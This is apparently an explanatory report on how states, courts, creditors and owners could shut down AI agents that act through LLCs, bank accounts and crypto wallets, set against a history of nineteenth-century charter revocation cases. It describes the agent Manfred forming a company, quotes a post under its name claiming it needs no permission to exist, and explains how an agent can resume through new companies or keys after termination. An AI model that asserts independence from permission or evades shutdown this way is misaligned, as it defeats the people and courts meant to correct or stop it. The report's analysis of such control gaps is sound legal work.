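# Legal mechanisms for terminating autonomous AI agents that act through companies, wallets and accounts

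## What has to be ended when an AI agent acts through a company

An AI agent is software that pursues goals by taking actions, such as paying a bill, agreeing a contract or writing code, without a person approving each one. Earlier agents mostly answered a prompt and stopped. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) treats OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular early that year, as a departure from those earlier agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) places today's agents somewhere between analytical tools and trading partners, able to start payments themselves in some settings.

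An AI agent needs a company, bank account or crypto wallet through which to make payments and contracts, and in 2026 several firms began supplying these to agents. If an agent does harm, or keeps running after its makers lose interest, a state, court or creditor may want to shut it down. American states have long had the power to revoke a corporation's charter, the grant that brings it into existence, but the charter is only one of the things that keep an agent in business.

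### Companies, accounts and wallets

A legal entity is a company, foundation or similar body that can legally own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The usual form for a small American company is the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. Even an LLC with a single member is legally separate from that member, so the company owns its van, signs its lease and is the party a customer would sue.

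Limited liability follows from that separation. If an LLC owes $100,000 and owns $8,000, its creditors share the $8,000. The member loses what she put in but keeps her house. But a court can "pierce the veil" and make the member pay the company's debts if she treated the company's money as her own. She is also liable for any wrong she commits herself. Miller (2018), in a survey of LLC cases, puts these under separate headings. The difference matters because a claim about the member's own conduct needs no proof that she abused the company.

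Software has none of this standing, and no American state lets a program hold property in its own right. An AI agent is also not an "agent" in the legal sense, which means a person who acts for someone else and owes them duties. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency (2006) excludes computer programs from that role. Still, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that no human has reviewed, and it binds the people or companies using the programs.

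A company gives the agent a name in which to own property and sign contracts. Limited liability protects the humans behind the agent, which has no personal assets to lose. If a program controls money without a company, somebody has to work out which human owns it. An LLC settles that question by being the owner, and the program can go on spending.

The bank account lets the company receive wires, pay suppliers and hold dollars. A self-custodied crypto wallet has no bank or exchange in between, so whoever holds its secret key controls the money, and software can hold a key. Wallets also suit very small payments. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, an article from June 2026, puts the minimum fee on a card payment at around thirty cents, against roughly a fifth of a cent on x402, a payment standard that the crypto exchange Coinbase created for machines.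 It reports 75.41 million x402 transactions worth $24.24 million over thirty days in May, an average of about 32 cents each, nearly all of which would have gone to fees if the payments had been made by card.

### Manfred

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a small project that builds financial services for agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company on its own, and the crypto news site CoinDesk reported the story the same day. ClawBank said that nobody had directly instructed the agent to form the company. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) quotes the project's developer, Justice Conder, as saying that, to the project's knowledge, no AI agent had before "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation". JBizNews identifies the company as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio, which makes it a limited liability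 company, not a corporation. Manfred also had an employer identification number (EIN), which the Internal Revenue Service gives to businesses for tax purposes, a federally insured bank account, and a wallet that could handle more than 30 cryptocurrencies.

Manfred's company needed permission from at least three institutions, each of which asks for a human or a firm. *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* (da Costa, 2026) quotes a contrary claim, "I do not need permission to exist," from a post under Manfred's name.

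Ohio had to accept the filing, and Ohio law requires every LLC to name a resident or a firm in the state to receive legal papers. It is unclear who did what at this step. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that no human signed the founding documents. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, an equally enthusiastic piece, reports that a human was involved "only at the original filing step". These accounts conflict unless they refer to different filings.

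The tax number is harder to reconcile with ClawBank's story. Under the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, an applicant must name a person as the "responsible party" who controls the entity and manages its funds. Someone who only lends a name while the company forms does not count. The person needs a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number, as the IRS explained when it stopped companies from using their own tax numbers to get more. An individual with authority to bind the company must also sign the form, according to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*. BlockEden.xyz concludes that either the form named Conder or some other human, in which case Manfred is not the controller on record, or the form was inaccurate. The first is much more likely, because Manfred has no Social Security number to enter.

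Federal rules require banks to verify the identity of the people who own or control a company customer. Manfred has no passport, as BlockEden.xyz points out, and ClawBank has not explained whose document the bank accepted. Manfred's manifesto, published in April, already claimed a bank account, but according to JBizNews the manifesto came before the company's registration in Ohio. A company cannot have an account before it exists, so either the manifesto was wrong or the account belonged to someone else at that point.

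The wallet is the only item on the list that software can set up without an official's consent. The agent may well have filled in all the forms, which would change who does the paperwork. The evidence for anything beyond that comes from ClawBank's announcement and Conder's interviews, and none of the coverage includes the bank's name or the tax form.

Redwerk's *Responsibility Gap* (2026) reports that ClawBank now sells company formation to customers, with an agent operating the company from the first day. In June ClawBank and a partner, Shodai, announced that two incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. A human still chose the purpose, since Conder had given the agents a single goal, to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something" (quoted in Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*). In May he had hoped that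 Manfred would be trading crypto by the end of the month. ClawBank has since released a trading product, but neither account of the June deal mentions a trade by Manfred or any income.

### Meow's version

Meow, a San Francisco startup that offers business accounts through partner banks, sells something very similar but describes it very differently. Its agent walks a human through the process. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* (2026) lists identity checks among the tasks an agent can complete from one prompt, but Meow's own guide, *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026), calls the identity check "the one step that requires a human, by design". This discrepancy is a reason to read the Manfred coverage cautiously.

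In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, Crawford (2026) describes a real session in which he pasted a prompt into Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude asked him for the entity type, state, name and beneficial owner (the human who ultimately owns or controls the company). He proved his identity on his phone through Plaid, a verification firm, using his Social Security number, driver's licence and a selfie. The software filed with Delaware, applied for the tax number and assembled the bank application. Delaware still had to accept the company, the IRS had to issue the number, and the partner bank ran its own compliance review before it opened the account. The agent then issued a card with a $5,000 monthly cap and invoiced a friend of Crawford's who had agreed to be the test customer.

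ClawBank was subject to the same IRS and banking rules, so Manfred's formation was probably much like Crawford's and included a human step that the account of it left out.

For anyone who later wants to stop the agent, though, the paperwork matters less than who controls the spending afterwards. By default, Meow lets an agent read the account and propose payments, which a human approves or rejects. A customer can instead choose "full autonomy", which lets the agent pay without asking. In both cases the customer can revoke the agent's access key, which Arvanaghi says cuts off access immediately. SiliconANGLE reports that Coinbase offers a similar range for trading, from a single recommendation to an agent that runs a strategy alone. Other institutions are stricter. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* found no broker that let an agent withdraw or move client money.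 Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that JPMorgan and other big banks restrict agents' access to consumer accounts, while smaller banks allow it.

### Four meanings of termination

"Termination" sounds like a single act. With an agent that trades through a company, it can mean any of the following:

- ending the company's legal existence, which begins with dissolution, after which the company may only settle its affairs (lawyers call this winding up);
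- taking its money, by freezing or seizing what it holds in accounts and wallets;
- stopping the running software, by switching off its servers or withdrawing the model and keys it depends on;
- preventing a return, so that the same agent, or the same people with a copy of it, cannot start again through a new company.

An invented example shows how separate these things can be. An LLC's AI agent sells logos online. The company rents a server and has $20,000 in the bank and $5,000 in a wallet whose key the agent holds.

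If the state dissolves the LLC over an unpaid annual fee, the software keeps taking orders and the wallet keeps paying for the server. If a creditor with a court judgment empties the bank account of an LLC in good standing, the company stays on the register, the agent keeps working, and next month's sales begin to refill the account. If the hosting firm cuts off the server, sales stop, but the LLC still exists, with its $25,000 and any debts, and anyone with a copy of the agent's files can start the agent on another machine. Finally, a court might forbid the founder to set up another company for the agent, but that order would not affect the existing company, money or software.

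An agent whose company has been shut down can return through a new one quickly and for little money. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, puts the time to set up a new company and account at fifteen minutes. Naive, a competing service, charges $249 for the state filing, the registered agent (the person or firm that receives a company's legal papers) and the tax application, after an identity check. According to the National Law Review, the IRS issues one tax number per responsible party per day, a limit that still allows one person to set up 365 new companies a year.

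Crawford also says that when an operator retires an agent, the LLC dissolves, the account closes, the card stops working and the bookkeeping file is archived. This list leaves out the software and any unpaid creditors, whom the law puts ahead of the owner in any winding up.

### Who wants it ended, and what they can ask for

The owner can terminate an agent most easily, because she can dissolve the company, close the account, revoke the keys and switch off the server without going to court. If she has fallen out with a co-owner, she can ask a court to dissolve the LLC. All of this depends on having an owner who is paying attention. ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, argues that a human beneficiary should stand behind even a company that AI creates and controls, though it foresees cases where that person's role is very remote. Some scholars argue that software could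 control an LLC with no members left, and a 2026 draft bill in Delaware would create a company with an AI as its manager.

A creditor wants payment, and can sue, win a judgment and collect from the company's property, or join other creditors in pushing an insolvent company into bankruptcy, where a trustee sells its assets. Winning may be simple, because a company needs a lawyer to appear in court. The Wyoming Chancery Court (2025) gave an LLC that had appeared without a lawyer 14 days to find one or drop out of the case. A defendant company without a lawyer will usually lose by default. But the creditor can collect only from what the company owns, and has no particular reason to want the software stopped. If the agent earns well, the creditor may prefer to keep it running.

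Someone the agent has defrauded or defamed, for example, can ask for damages and an injunction, a court order to stop. Redwerk cites the case in which a Canadian small claims tribunal held Air Canada liable for a discount that its chatbot had invented. That is encouraging for victims, but an airline can pay damages, and an agent's LLC may not be able to. Crawford recommends a separate LLC for each agent so that a claim reaches only that LLC's assets, "subject to standard veil-piercing analysis". If the LLC has only $300, the victim needs a human defendant, who could be liable either because a court pierces the veil or because that person was careless in deploying the agent.

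State attorneys general and regulators can seek the widest range of remedies, including, depending on the statute, dissolution, penalties, asset freezes and orders against the people involved. They are also the most likely to want all four kinds of termination at once, which no single defendant can deliver. A court or registry ends the company. A bank, or whoever holds the wallet's key, controls the money. A hosting firm may control the server, and anyone willing to put a name and Social Security number on the form can start another company.

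## How courts revoked corporate charters and enforced the judgment

In the nineteenth century, a state could sue to revoke a company's charter. If the state won, the company ceased to exist legally. Whether the business also ended depended on what the court did with the company's property and managers, and in the most famous cases the business survived.

An attorney general could not cancel a charter without a court judgment. In *The State vs. The Real Estate Bank*, a case from the 1840s, the Arkansas Supreme Court treated the charter as a contract in which the state had promised to leave the company alone and the company had promised to do what the state created it for. If the state thought the company had broken its promise, it had to prove this at trial.

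### The writ, and who could use it

The state usually sued by quo warranto (Latin for "by what authority"), an action demanding that a company show its right to the powers it was using. *A Treatise on Extraordinary Legal Remedies* (High, 1896) traces the action to 1198, when the Crown used it against the holder of a church. Edward I used it against barons who had lost the documents supporting their privileges. Crown lawyers later replaced the original writ with a quicker "information in the nature of quo warranto", which began as a criminal charge and became a civil suit in all but form. Many American courts used this newer version but still called it quo warranto.

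The Crown had abused this procedure in the past. In 1683 Charles II's judges seized the charter of the City of London, partly because the City had charged market tolls and partly because its council had sent the king a petition that the Crown considered libellous. High counts 81 informations against towns under Charles and his successor, James II. Parliament reversed the London judgment after the revolution of 1688. Although the Arkansas judges denounced the London case as tyranny, they relied on it as authority for the procedure.

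Lawyers could also use scire facias, a writ that ordered the holder of a grant to show why a court should not cancel it. American attorneys general commonly used quo warranto both against lawful companies that had abused their powers and against bodies that acted as corporations but, because of some defect, had no right to. An English judge had once said that scire facias was for the first kind of case and quo warranto for the second. The Supreme Court of South Carolina, in *State v. Bank of Charleston* (1842), considered this a passing remark. It had found no English or American case that doubted the use of quo warranto against a company for abuse.

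The South Carolina judges also had to decide whether a bank's contracts were valid if it signed them after misbehaving but before anyone sued. If a bank loses its charter at the moment it misbehaves, it has no legal existence from then on. The judges answered that the bank continues to exist in fact until judgment, and that its dealings in the meantime are valid. They thought any other rule would be dangerous for the many people who do business with banks.

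The action to revoke a charter belonged to the state, and an attorney general could file it on his own initiative. According to *Quo Warranto in Missouri* (1972), a law review note, a private person in that state could pursue the action only with a special interest in the matter, the consent of a government attorney (who could refuse for any reason) and the court's permission. Ordinary victims had to sue for damages. In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co* (1890), the New York Court of Appeals explained that the state "does not concern itself with the quarrels of private litigants" and acts only where the public has something at stake.

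### Grounds that failed and one that worked

The Arkansas judges recognised two grounds for forfeiture, misuse of the charter and non-use. Misuse had to make the company less useful to the people it was supposed to serve or injure the public in some other way. Exceeding the powers in the charter, known as acting ultra vires, counted as misuse on the same condition. The New York judges asked first whether the company had exceeded its powers and then whether doing so harmed or threatened the public, so a company that exceeded its powers but hurt only a business partner would keep its charter.

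The state could lose even against a failing company. Arkansas had chartered the Real Estate Bank and given it state bonds to sell. By 1842 the bank had stopped redeeming its notes in coin, failed to pay interest on the bonds and handed its property to trustees. The attorney general argued seven grounds for forfeiting the bank's charter, and six failed.

| What the state alleged | Result | The court's reason |
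|---|---|---|
| The bank had refused since 1839 to redeem its notes in gold or silver | Failed | The charter already set a penalty, damages of 10% a year, and the state had since borrowed from the bank |
| The bank had been insolvent since April 1842 | Failed | The judges gave no separate reason, and said that long, hopeless insolvency would be enough |
| The bank had assigned all its property to trustees | Succeeded | A bank with no property cannot do what its charter requires |
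| It had sold 500 state bonds below face value | Failed | The state gave up the point by borrowing from the bank afterwards |
| It had pledged 500 of the state bonds as security | Failed | The state gave up this point too |
| It had stopped paying interest on the bonds | Failed | This was an ordinary breach, with ordinary remedies |
| It had abandoned its business | Failed | The state had to identify an act of surrender, and inactivity was not one |

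The loan badly weakened the state's case. In December 1840, a year after the bank stopped paying coin, the legislature authorised the governor to borrow $50,000 from it, and he borrowed $38,000. The court compared the state to a landlord who knows that a tenant has broken the lease but accepts the next rent. The state could not claim it had not known, because the suspension of coin payments was public knowledge and the state appointed some of the bank's directors.

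The judges rejected the abandonment allegation because they read it as a claim that the bank had given its charter back, which they held it could not do by silence. The result looks odd next to the rule that non-use forfeits a charter, and a better-drafted allegation might have survived.

The bank's lawyers conceded the only ground on which the state succeeded. They had little reason to contest it, because the bank had already transferred all its property to trustees. The state accepted in its pleading that the transfer was valid, so the judgment ended the bank's corporate existence but left the property with the trustees.

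### Waiver, delay and smaller penalties

A state could unintentionally waive its right to revoke a company's charter. An 1839 South Carolina act let the Bank of Charleston choose when to collect a last instalment of $50 on its new shares. The Supreme Court of South Carolina held that the act waived any forfeiture for the bank's earlier refusal to pay coin, because the legislature could hardly give a company new powers while maintaining that it had no right to exist.

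High explains that where no statute set a time limit, the state could generally sue over a public right no matter how long it had waited, although some courts refused to act against railways and turnpikes after officials had raised no objection for many years. Ohio had a five-year limit on suits to forfeit a charter.

A company could not necessarily avoid forfeiting its charter by starting to dissolve itself first. In *People v. Seneca Lake Grape and Wine Company* (1889), the New York Supreme Court let the state's forfeiture action go ahead even though the directors had already begun their own dissolution proceeding.

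When a state won, the court did not always revoke the whole charter. It could order "ouster" from a single power, which meant the company had to stop one activity but could carry on with the rest. Missouri's courts did this to a debt collection firm that had been practising law without a licence. Courts could also impose a fine, or threaten full ouster if the company failed to pay one. Judges liked these lesser penalties, and the Arkansas judges admitted that courts "will always lean against a forfeiture".

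### What happened to the property and the debts

Courts may have been reluctant to revoke charters partly because of the old common law rule on what happened to a dissolved corporation's property and debts. According to Blackstone's *Commentaries*, the standard eighteenth-century account of English law, the corporation's land went back to whoever had granted it, and all debts owed by or to the corporation were cancelled. Movable property went to the Crown, or in America to the state.

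Suppose a turnpike company had acquired a strip of land from a farmer, had $3,000 in cash and owed its builder $2,000. After forfeiture, the farmer would get the land back, the state would get the cash, and the builder would get nothing.

That is an absurd way to treat the builder, and American law moved away from it. In 1824 Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice sitting in a lower court, held that a bank's capital was a trust fund for its creditors, who could claim it even after it had been paid out to shareholders. Legislatures passed statutes that preserved the debts and put someone in charge of paying them. This was sometimes the last board of directors, acting as trustees, and sometimes a receiver, whom the court appointed to take control of the property. High describes trustees whom the Illinois legislature appointed for a defunct state bank. They took charge of its assets, divided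 its coin among the creditors in proportion to what each was owed, and issued certificates for the unpaid balance.

The change also made forfeiture much more useful to the state. Under the old rule, an attorney general who won might ruin thousands of innocent noteholders. With a receiver in place, the state could end the company, pay its creditors and keep its managers from using its assets. The fights over the trusts show most clearly how well this worked against a determined business.

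### The Sugar Trust moves to New Jersey

In 1887 the owners of most sugar refineries in the United States combined their businesses. Shareholders in each refining company transferred their shares to a board of eleven men and received certificates in return. Each company paid its profits to the board, which pooled them and paid one dividend to all certificate holders. Refineries organised as partnerships first had to become corporations so they would have shares to transfer.

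The North River Sugar Refining Company of New York voted unanimously in April 1887 to join the sugar trust, and its secretary signed the agreement that September. In November the shareholders resolved that they had never agreed to anything. Three weeks later they sold all their shares for $325,000 to John Searles, a member of the trust's board, who exchanged them for trust certificates with a face value of $700,000, less a 15% deduction. Searles became president of the company and shut the refinery. It was still closed when Judge Barrett heard *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co* (1889) in the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court. The certificates issued for North River's shares had meanwhile earned a dividend from other refineries' profits.

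New York asked for the full penalty, forfeiture and dissolution. The company replied that it had done nothing, because its shareholders had made the deal with their own property. Barrett ruled for the state in January 1889, and *American Trade Trusts*, *American Trade Trusts*

, a newspaper report from that month, called the decision a "death blow to the system".

The Court of Appeals upheld the decision in June 1890. The judges reasoned that when every shareholder and director acts together, the company itself has acted, even if its minutes don't record it. The company had put itself under the control of an outside board and joined what amounted to a partnership of corporations, which New York law did not allow. Judge Finch called the penalty "corporate death" but declined to decide anything about monopoly or prices.

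The order therefore dissolved just one company, whose only refinery had been shut for more than two years. A receiver for North River could reach only North River's property. But the court's reasoning put every other New York refinery in the combination at risk, so the combination's owners reorganised it as the American Sugar Refining Company, a single corporation chartered in New Jersey. They did this in January 1891, about seven months after the final ruling and two years after Barrett's, and certificate holders received shares in the new company. This ended the trust, but the same people still ran the business, and within about two years the new company controlled nearly all the sugar refining in the country.

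### Standard Oil keeps its Ohio charter

John D. Rockefeller's oil companies had used the same structure since 1882. Nine trustees in New York held 34,993 of the 35,000 shares in the Standard Oil Company of Ohio, and the directors kept the other seven shares. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued in 1890. According to Ida Tarbell's history of the company, republished as The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, the political fixer Mark Hanna was among those who tried to talk him out of it.

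In *State v. Standard Oil Co* (1892), Watson asked the Ohio Supreme Court to forfeit the company's charter. The court held that the trust agreement was the company's own act, exceeded its powers and aimed at a monopoly. But it refused forfeiture because the company had joined the agreement in 1882 and the five-year limit had expired. Watson argued that the state had learned of the agreement only in late 1889, but the court held that the state's ignorance did not suspend the limit.

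His petition had also asked for any other relief the court thought proper, so the case could still succeed. Ohio allowed twenty years to challenge a company's use of a particular power, so the judges ousted the company from the power to make or perform the trust agreement. They specified that the company would break the order by recognising the transfer of shares to the trustees, paying them dividends or letting them vote.

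The order came on 2 March 1892, and on 21 March the trust's certificate holders resolved to dissolve it. Tarbell's chapter calls this only an "apparent dissolution". Large holders exchanged their certificates for shares in the separate companies, which left the same men in control of each one, and many certificates remained outstanding for years. In 1897 a later attorney general, Frank Monnett, accused the Ohio company of contempt, meaning disobedience of a court order, but his case ended without a finding against the company.

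By then the owners had a better structure, because the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey had acquired the other companies' shares in 1899. The U.S. Supreme Court considered that acquisition in *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U.S.* (1911) and broke up the group under federal antitrust law, nineteen years after the Ohio judgment. The Ohio company kept its charter and its refinery throughout.

The New York and Ohio judges both had to decide when people's acts count as a company's, and their answers matter for companies run by software. The Ohio Supreme Court said that a corporation has no will of its own and can no more defy its members than a house can defy its owner. That description poorly fits an LLC whose AI agent signs a contract that no human has read. The New York Court of Appeals held that directors who stand by while others misuse the company are responsible for corporate neglect,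 even if they never pass a resolution. If a company run by an AI agent has an owner who fails to supervise the agent, the state could apply the same reasoning to that owner.

### Waters-Pierce returns to Texas in 73 days

The Waters-Pierce Oil Company sold kerosene and other petroleum products in Texas under a Missouri charter. Texas could not dissolve a Missouri corporation, but it could cancel the company's permit to do business in the state. In 1897 the Texas attorney general sued to do so under the state's antitrust law, arguing that Waters-Pierce was part of the Standard Oil combination. He won, and on 19 March 1900 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Waters-Pierce Oil Company v. Texas* because a state may set whatever conditions it likes for companies from elsewhere.

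Texas had won everything it asked for, but the owners dissolved the company and organised a new one in Missouri on 29 May 1900. It had the same name and the same amount of stock, divided among the shareholders in the same proportions. Texas gave the new company a permit on 31 May, according to *Waters-Pierce Oil Co. v. State*, a judgment from the later litigation. That was 73 days after the Supreme Court's ruling.

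Texas sued again in 1907, alleging that Standard Oil still owned most of the company's stock, some of it held for a time in the name of its president, Henry Clay Pierce, and that the reorganisation was meant to defeat the first judgment. The state also sought the maximum penalty under the 1899 antitrust act, which allowed between $200 and $5,000 for each day of violation. A jury set the penalty at $1,500 a day for 1,033 days, plus $50 a day for 1,480 days under a milder act of 1903, for a total of $1,623,500. The court also cancelled the company's permit.

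The company argued that it was being punished for an agreement its predecessor had made. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in January 1909. The new charter did not protect the company, because the jury had found that it joined the old agreement and continued to carry it out.

Texas also secured the property before the appeals ended. The trial court appointed a receiver for the company's assets in the state, and the company challenged the order in the Court of Appeals of Texas in *Waters-Pierce Oil Co. v. State* (1907). A federal court then appointed its own receiver for the same property. The U.S. Supreme Court decided between the two courts' claims in *Palmer v. Texas* (1909), and the state's receiver prevailed. According to *Waters-Pierce Oil Co. Denied a Re-Hearing*, a newspaper report from that April, the federal receiver was preparing to hand over the property, and the company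 planned to pay the fine and accrued penalties, nearly $2 million, in cash.

Texas collected its money about two years after the verdict and twelve years after it first sued. Pierce and a partner formed the Pierce-Fordyce Oil Association, which bought the Texas properties soon afterwards. Texas had made the offence very expensive, which New York and Ohio had failed to do, but the depots still sold oil and Pierce was still involved in selling it.

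### The debenture company that could not start again

All of these businesses were profitable and sold something people wanted, so their owners had good reason to rebuild. The New Orleans Debenture Redemption Company was much weaker. It sold debentures, or company IOUs, in monthly instalments and promised customers a 50% profit. Customers who stopped paying lost everything they had put in. According to the evidence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Orleans Debenture Redemption Co. v. Louisiana* (1901), the company probably could not pay the remaining customers without the money from those who dropped out, and perhaps not even with it. After five years its debts exceeded its assets.

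Louisiana's attorney general asked the court to declare the charter void or, alternatively, to forfeit it because shareholders had not paid cash for their stock. The trial judge declared it void. In his view the company had never lawfully existed, so this was not strictly a forfeiture, but the action was in the nature of quo warranto and the practical result was the same.

Besides revoking the charter, the judge's decree barred the company and its officers from collecting instalments, paying out money, cancelling customers' debentures or moving assets out of the state. It also permanently forbade them to act as a corporation. The judge then ordered the officers to give all the assets and books to a liquidator, who had to post a $10,000 bond.

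The company and its shareholders appealed rather than comply immediately. The Louisiana Supreme Court upheld the decree but left open whether the governor or the court should choose the liquidator. The shareholders also complained that the state had sued only the company and had never served them individually. The U.S. Supreme Court held in February 1901 that suing the company was enough.

The scheme needed new instalments every month, and the injunction stopped them. A replacement company would have faced the same obstacle, because the trial judge had ruled that no corporation could lawfully carry on this business in Louisiana. The promoters could have tried another state, where a Louisiana injunction would have been harder to enforce, but they would have had to find new customers while a liquidator held the old company's books.

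### Why some judgments had more force than others

The receiver made the largest difference. In 1900 Texas revoked the company's permit but left the owners their oil, depots and wagons, so they needed only a new certificate to carry on. In 1909 a receiver had a claim on all of that property, and the company paid. It helped that the assets were physical, because they were hard to move to Missouri quickly and stayed in place through years of appeals.

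Courts also directed their orders at the people who ran the company. Louisiana's decree required the president, the secretary and the general manager to hand over the books. Ohio's listed acts that only the company's directors could perform, so a breach would leave a trace in the share register. Courts could punish contempt of such orders with fines or jail, but that power did little in Ohio, where five years passed before an attorney general tried to use it. The New York judgment did not stop Searles and his colleagues from setting up their next company in New Jersey.

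An AI agent's company may have none of the things that made these orders enforceable. The logo-selling LLC described earlier rents its server and owns no building. A receiver could take over its $20,000 bank account with a court order and a letter to the bank, much as the Texas receiver took the depots, but could not move the $5,000 in the wallet until somebody produced the key.

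## How often charters were revoked and why the practice declined

No one has a complete count of the corporate charters that American states have revoked. The partial counts mostly cover lawsuits between 1865 and 1915. They show that some states, especially in the Midwest, sued companies over their charters fairly regularly, but they don't support the popular belief that revocation was once routine.

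### Where the popular claim comes from

According to an essay on the news site Common Dreams (2019), governments "routinely revoked corporate charters" from the country's founding onwards. The campaign group Reclaim Democracy publishes a similar history in which early corporations "were often terminated" for exceeding their authority or harming the public. *Taking Care of Business*, a 1993 pamphlet by the activists Richard Grossman and Frank Adams, strongly influenced the modern version of this history. They collected examples of banks that lost their charters for serious violations and turnpike companies that lost theirs for neglecting their roads.

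The examples prove that some charters were revoked, but showing that revocation was routine would also take some idea of how many banks and turnpikes broke the rules and kept their charters. Academic writing has since repeated the claim, still without a count. Noonan (2012), in *The Case for a Federal Corporate Charter Revocation Penalty*, cites a 2004 student article when he writes that states revoked or modified charters throughout the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries if legislatures thought a company was acting against the public interest.

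The Common Dreams essay quotes one primary source, an 1838 clause in Pennsylvania's constitution that required bank charters to let the legislature "alter, revoke, or annul" them. The clause is good evidence that Pennsylvanians wanted this power, but it doesn't show how often they used it. The essay also says the federal government ordered states to include revocation clauses in insurance charters in 1809 and in bank charters in 1814. That is hard to believe, because Hamill (1999), in *From Special Privilege to General Utility*, finds that federal law failed to establish a prominent role over corporations in this period.

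Some supposed revocations may have been charters that expired. Lamoreaux (2023), in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age*, lists time limits in early incorporation laws, such as 20 years for manufacturers under Pennsylvania's 1849 law and 50 years under New York's 1848 law. A legislature could end some companies by letting their charters expire. For example, President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States in 1832, and its existing charter expired in 1836.

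### What the counts show

There are cases and statutes from before the Civil War, but no reliable totals of charter revocations. Many of the known cases involve banks that stopped redeeming their notes after the financial panic of 1837, like the Arkansas bank described earlier. An 1843 Mississippi act set out how prosecutors should proceed against banks that had violated their charters. The standard history, James Willard Hurst's *The Legitimacy of the Business Corporation in the Law of the United States* (1970), doesn't provide totals either. Hamill points out that Hurst admitted he lacked a full inventory even of special charters, which legislatures granted by a separate act for each company. Her research team later found 19,998 special charters from 1875 onwards, but it counted charters granted, not revoked.

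The best figures come from two searches of legal databases. Nolette (2012), in *Litigating the "Public Interest" in the Gilded Age*, looked for quo warranto suits that states brought against corporations. Rauch (2020), in *Sherman's Missing "Supplement"*, looked for prosecutions under state antitrust statutes in the 19 states that had such statutes or close equivalents around the time Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890.

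| Source | What it counts | Period | Total | Most active states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolette | Reported quo warranto suits against corporations | 1865–1915 | About 400 | Ohio 62, Missouri 59, Illinois 41 |
| Nolette | Quo warranto suits against the largest trusts | 1887–1902 | 10 | Illinois 3 |
| Rauch | Prosecutions under state antitrust statutes | 1889–1914 | 71 | Missouri 14, Texas 12, Kansas 10 |

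Four hundred suits in 51 years is about eight a year for the whole country, and two-thirds of them were in the Midwest. Even if every suit had succeeded, there would have been roughly one revocation for every fifty of the special charters that Hamill found, and her figure leaves out all the companies that formed under general laws. (The two periods only partly overlap, so the ratio is rough.)

The true number of revocations could be higher or lower than 400. Nolette's database holds appeal decisions, so he would have missed a failing company that lost its charter at trial and didn't appeal. But he counted suits, not victories, and a court that ruled for the state might only forbid one activity rather than revoke the charter.

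State attorneys general won some relief in all eight of the famous trust suits on Nolette's list that began before 1900. Six ended in dissolution, Louisiana got an injunction against the cottonseed oil trust, and Ohio got a court order against Standard Oil. Of the two suits from 1902, Missouri's against the Armour meatpacking company ended only in fines and costs, and a court dismissed Colorado's against the smelter trust on procedural grounds.

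In Rauch's count, seven of 19 states brought no reported antitrust prosecution in 25 years, although all seven had an antitrust law. The federal government, which many people in 1890 had expected to play the smaller part, brought 148 cases over the same period. Lamoreaux thinks historians have underrated the states, and she quotes a journalist who wrote in 1908 that the antitrust laws of Texas, Missouri and their neighbours were "suddenly being enforced". Both accounts can be right because a handful of states brought most of the state suits.

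No comparable count covers the years after 1915, but lawyers agree that revocation became very rare. Noonan writes that all fifty states still have statutes allowing it and that officials "virtually never" use them. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a set of teaching materials, calls it an "extreme remedy that is seldom used" and gives two examples, a Nebraska whisky trust in 1890 and the advertising site Backpage.com in 2018. Backpage had little business left when the Delaware court ruled in November 2018, because federal agents had seized its website that April.

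### The Dartmouth College decision

In 1819 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* that a corporate charter was a contract, which a state could not cancel or rewrite on its own. States quickly found a way around the ruling, so it is a weaker explanation for the decline in revocations than it may seem. According to Lamoreaux, states began to reserve the right to change or revoke new charters in the charters themselves, and many later put the same reservation into their constitutions.

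In 1872 Massachusetts used its reserved power to repeal the charter of a company that hauled freight through the streets of Boston, and let a new company take over the old one's tracks in return for compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the repeal in *Greenwood v. Freight Company* (1881), but said the old company's shareholders kept their rights in its property.

The Dartmouth decision can't have ended the practice, because the major trust cases came about seventy years later. The decision restrained legislatures and had little to do with quo warranto, so attorneys general could still sue.

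### From special charters to general laws

To get an early charter, a company's founders had to persuade the legislature to pass an act creating the company. The act usually described a particular job, such as building a bridge. *Nineteenth-Century Jurisdictional Competition in the Granting of Corporate Privileges* (Butler, 1985) describes how general incorporation laws opened this privilege to anyone who filed a document.

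States moved slowly from special charters to general incorporation laws. Pennsylvania passed a general incorporation law for manufacturers in 1849, but fewer than a dozen companies used it in the first five years. In 1855 alone, the legislature passed 196 special acts to create business corporations or amend their charters. According to Lamoreaux, who gives these figures, 24 of the 38 states had banned special charters by 1880.

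General laws made revocation harder in two ways. First, officials stopped looking closely at who was forming a company. Lamoreaux found that in some states they only filed the papers in the county books with property deeds, because legislators assumed that the threat of dissolution would keep companies honest. The second change took longer, because early general laws still limited what a company could do, and states enforced those limits. Ohio and Missouri, for example, took insurance companies to court for selling kinds of insurance that their charters did not cover. Later laws let a company carry on any lawful business, so an attorney general could no longer win by showing that the company had strayed from its stated purpose. He had to prove that it had broken some other law.

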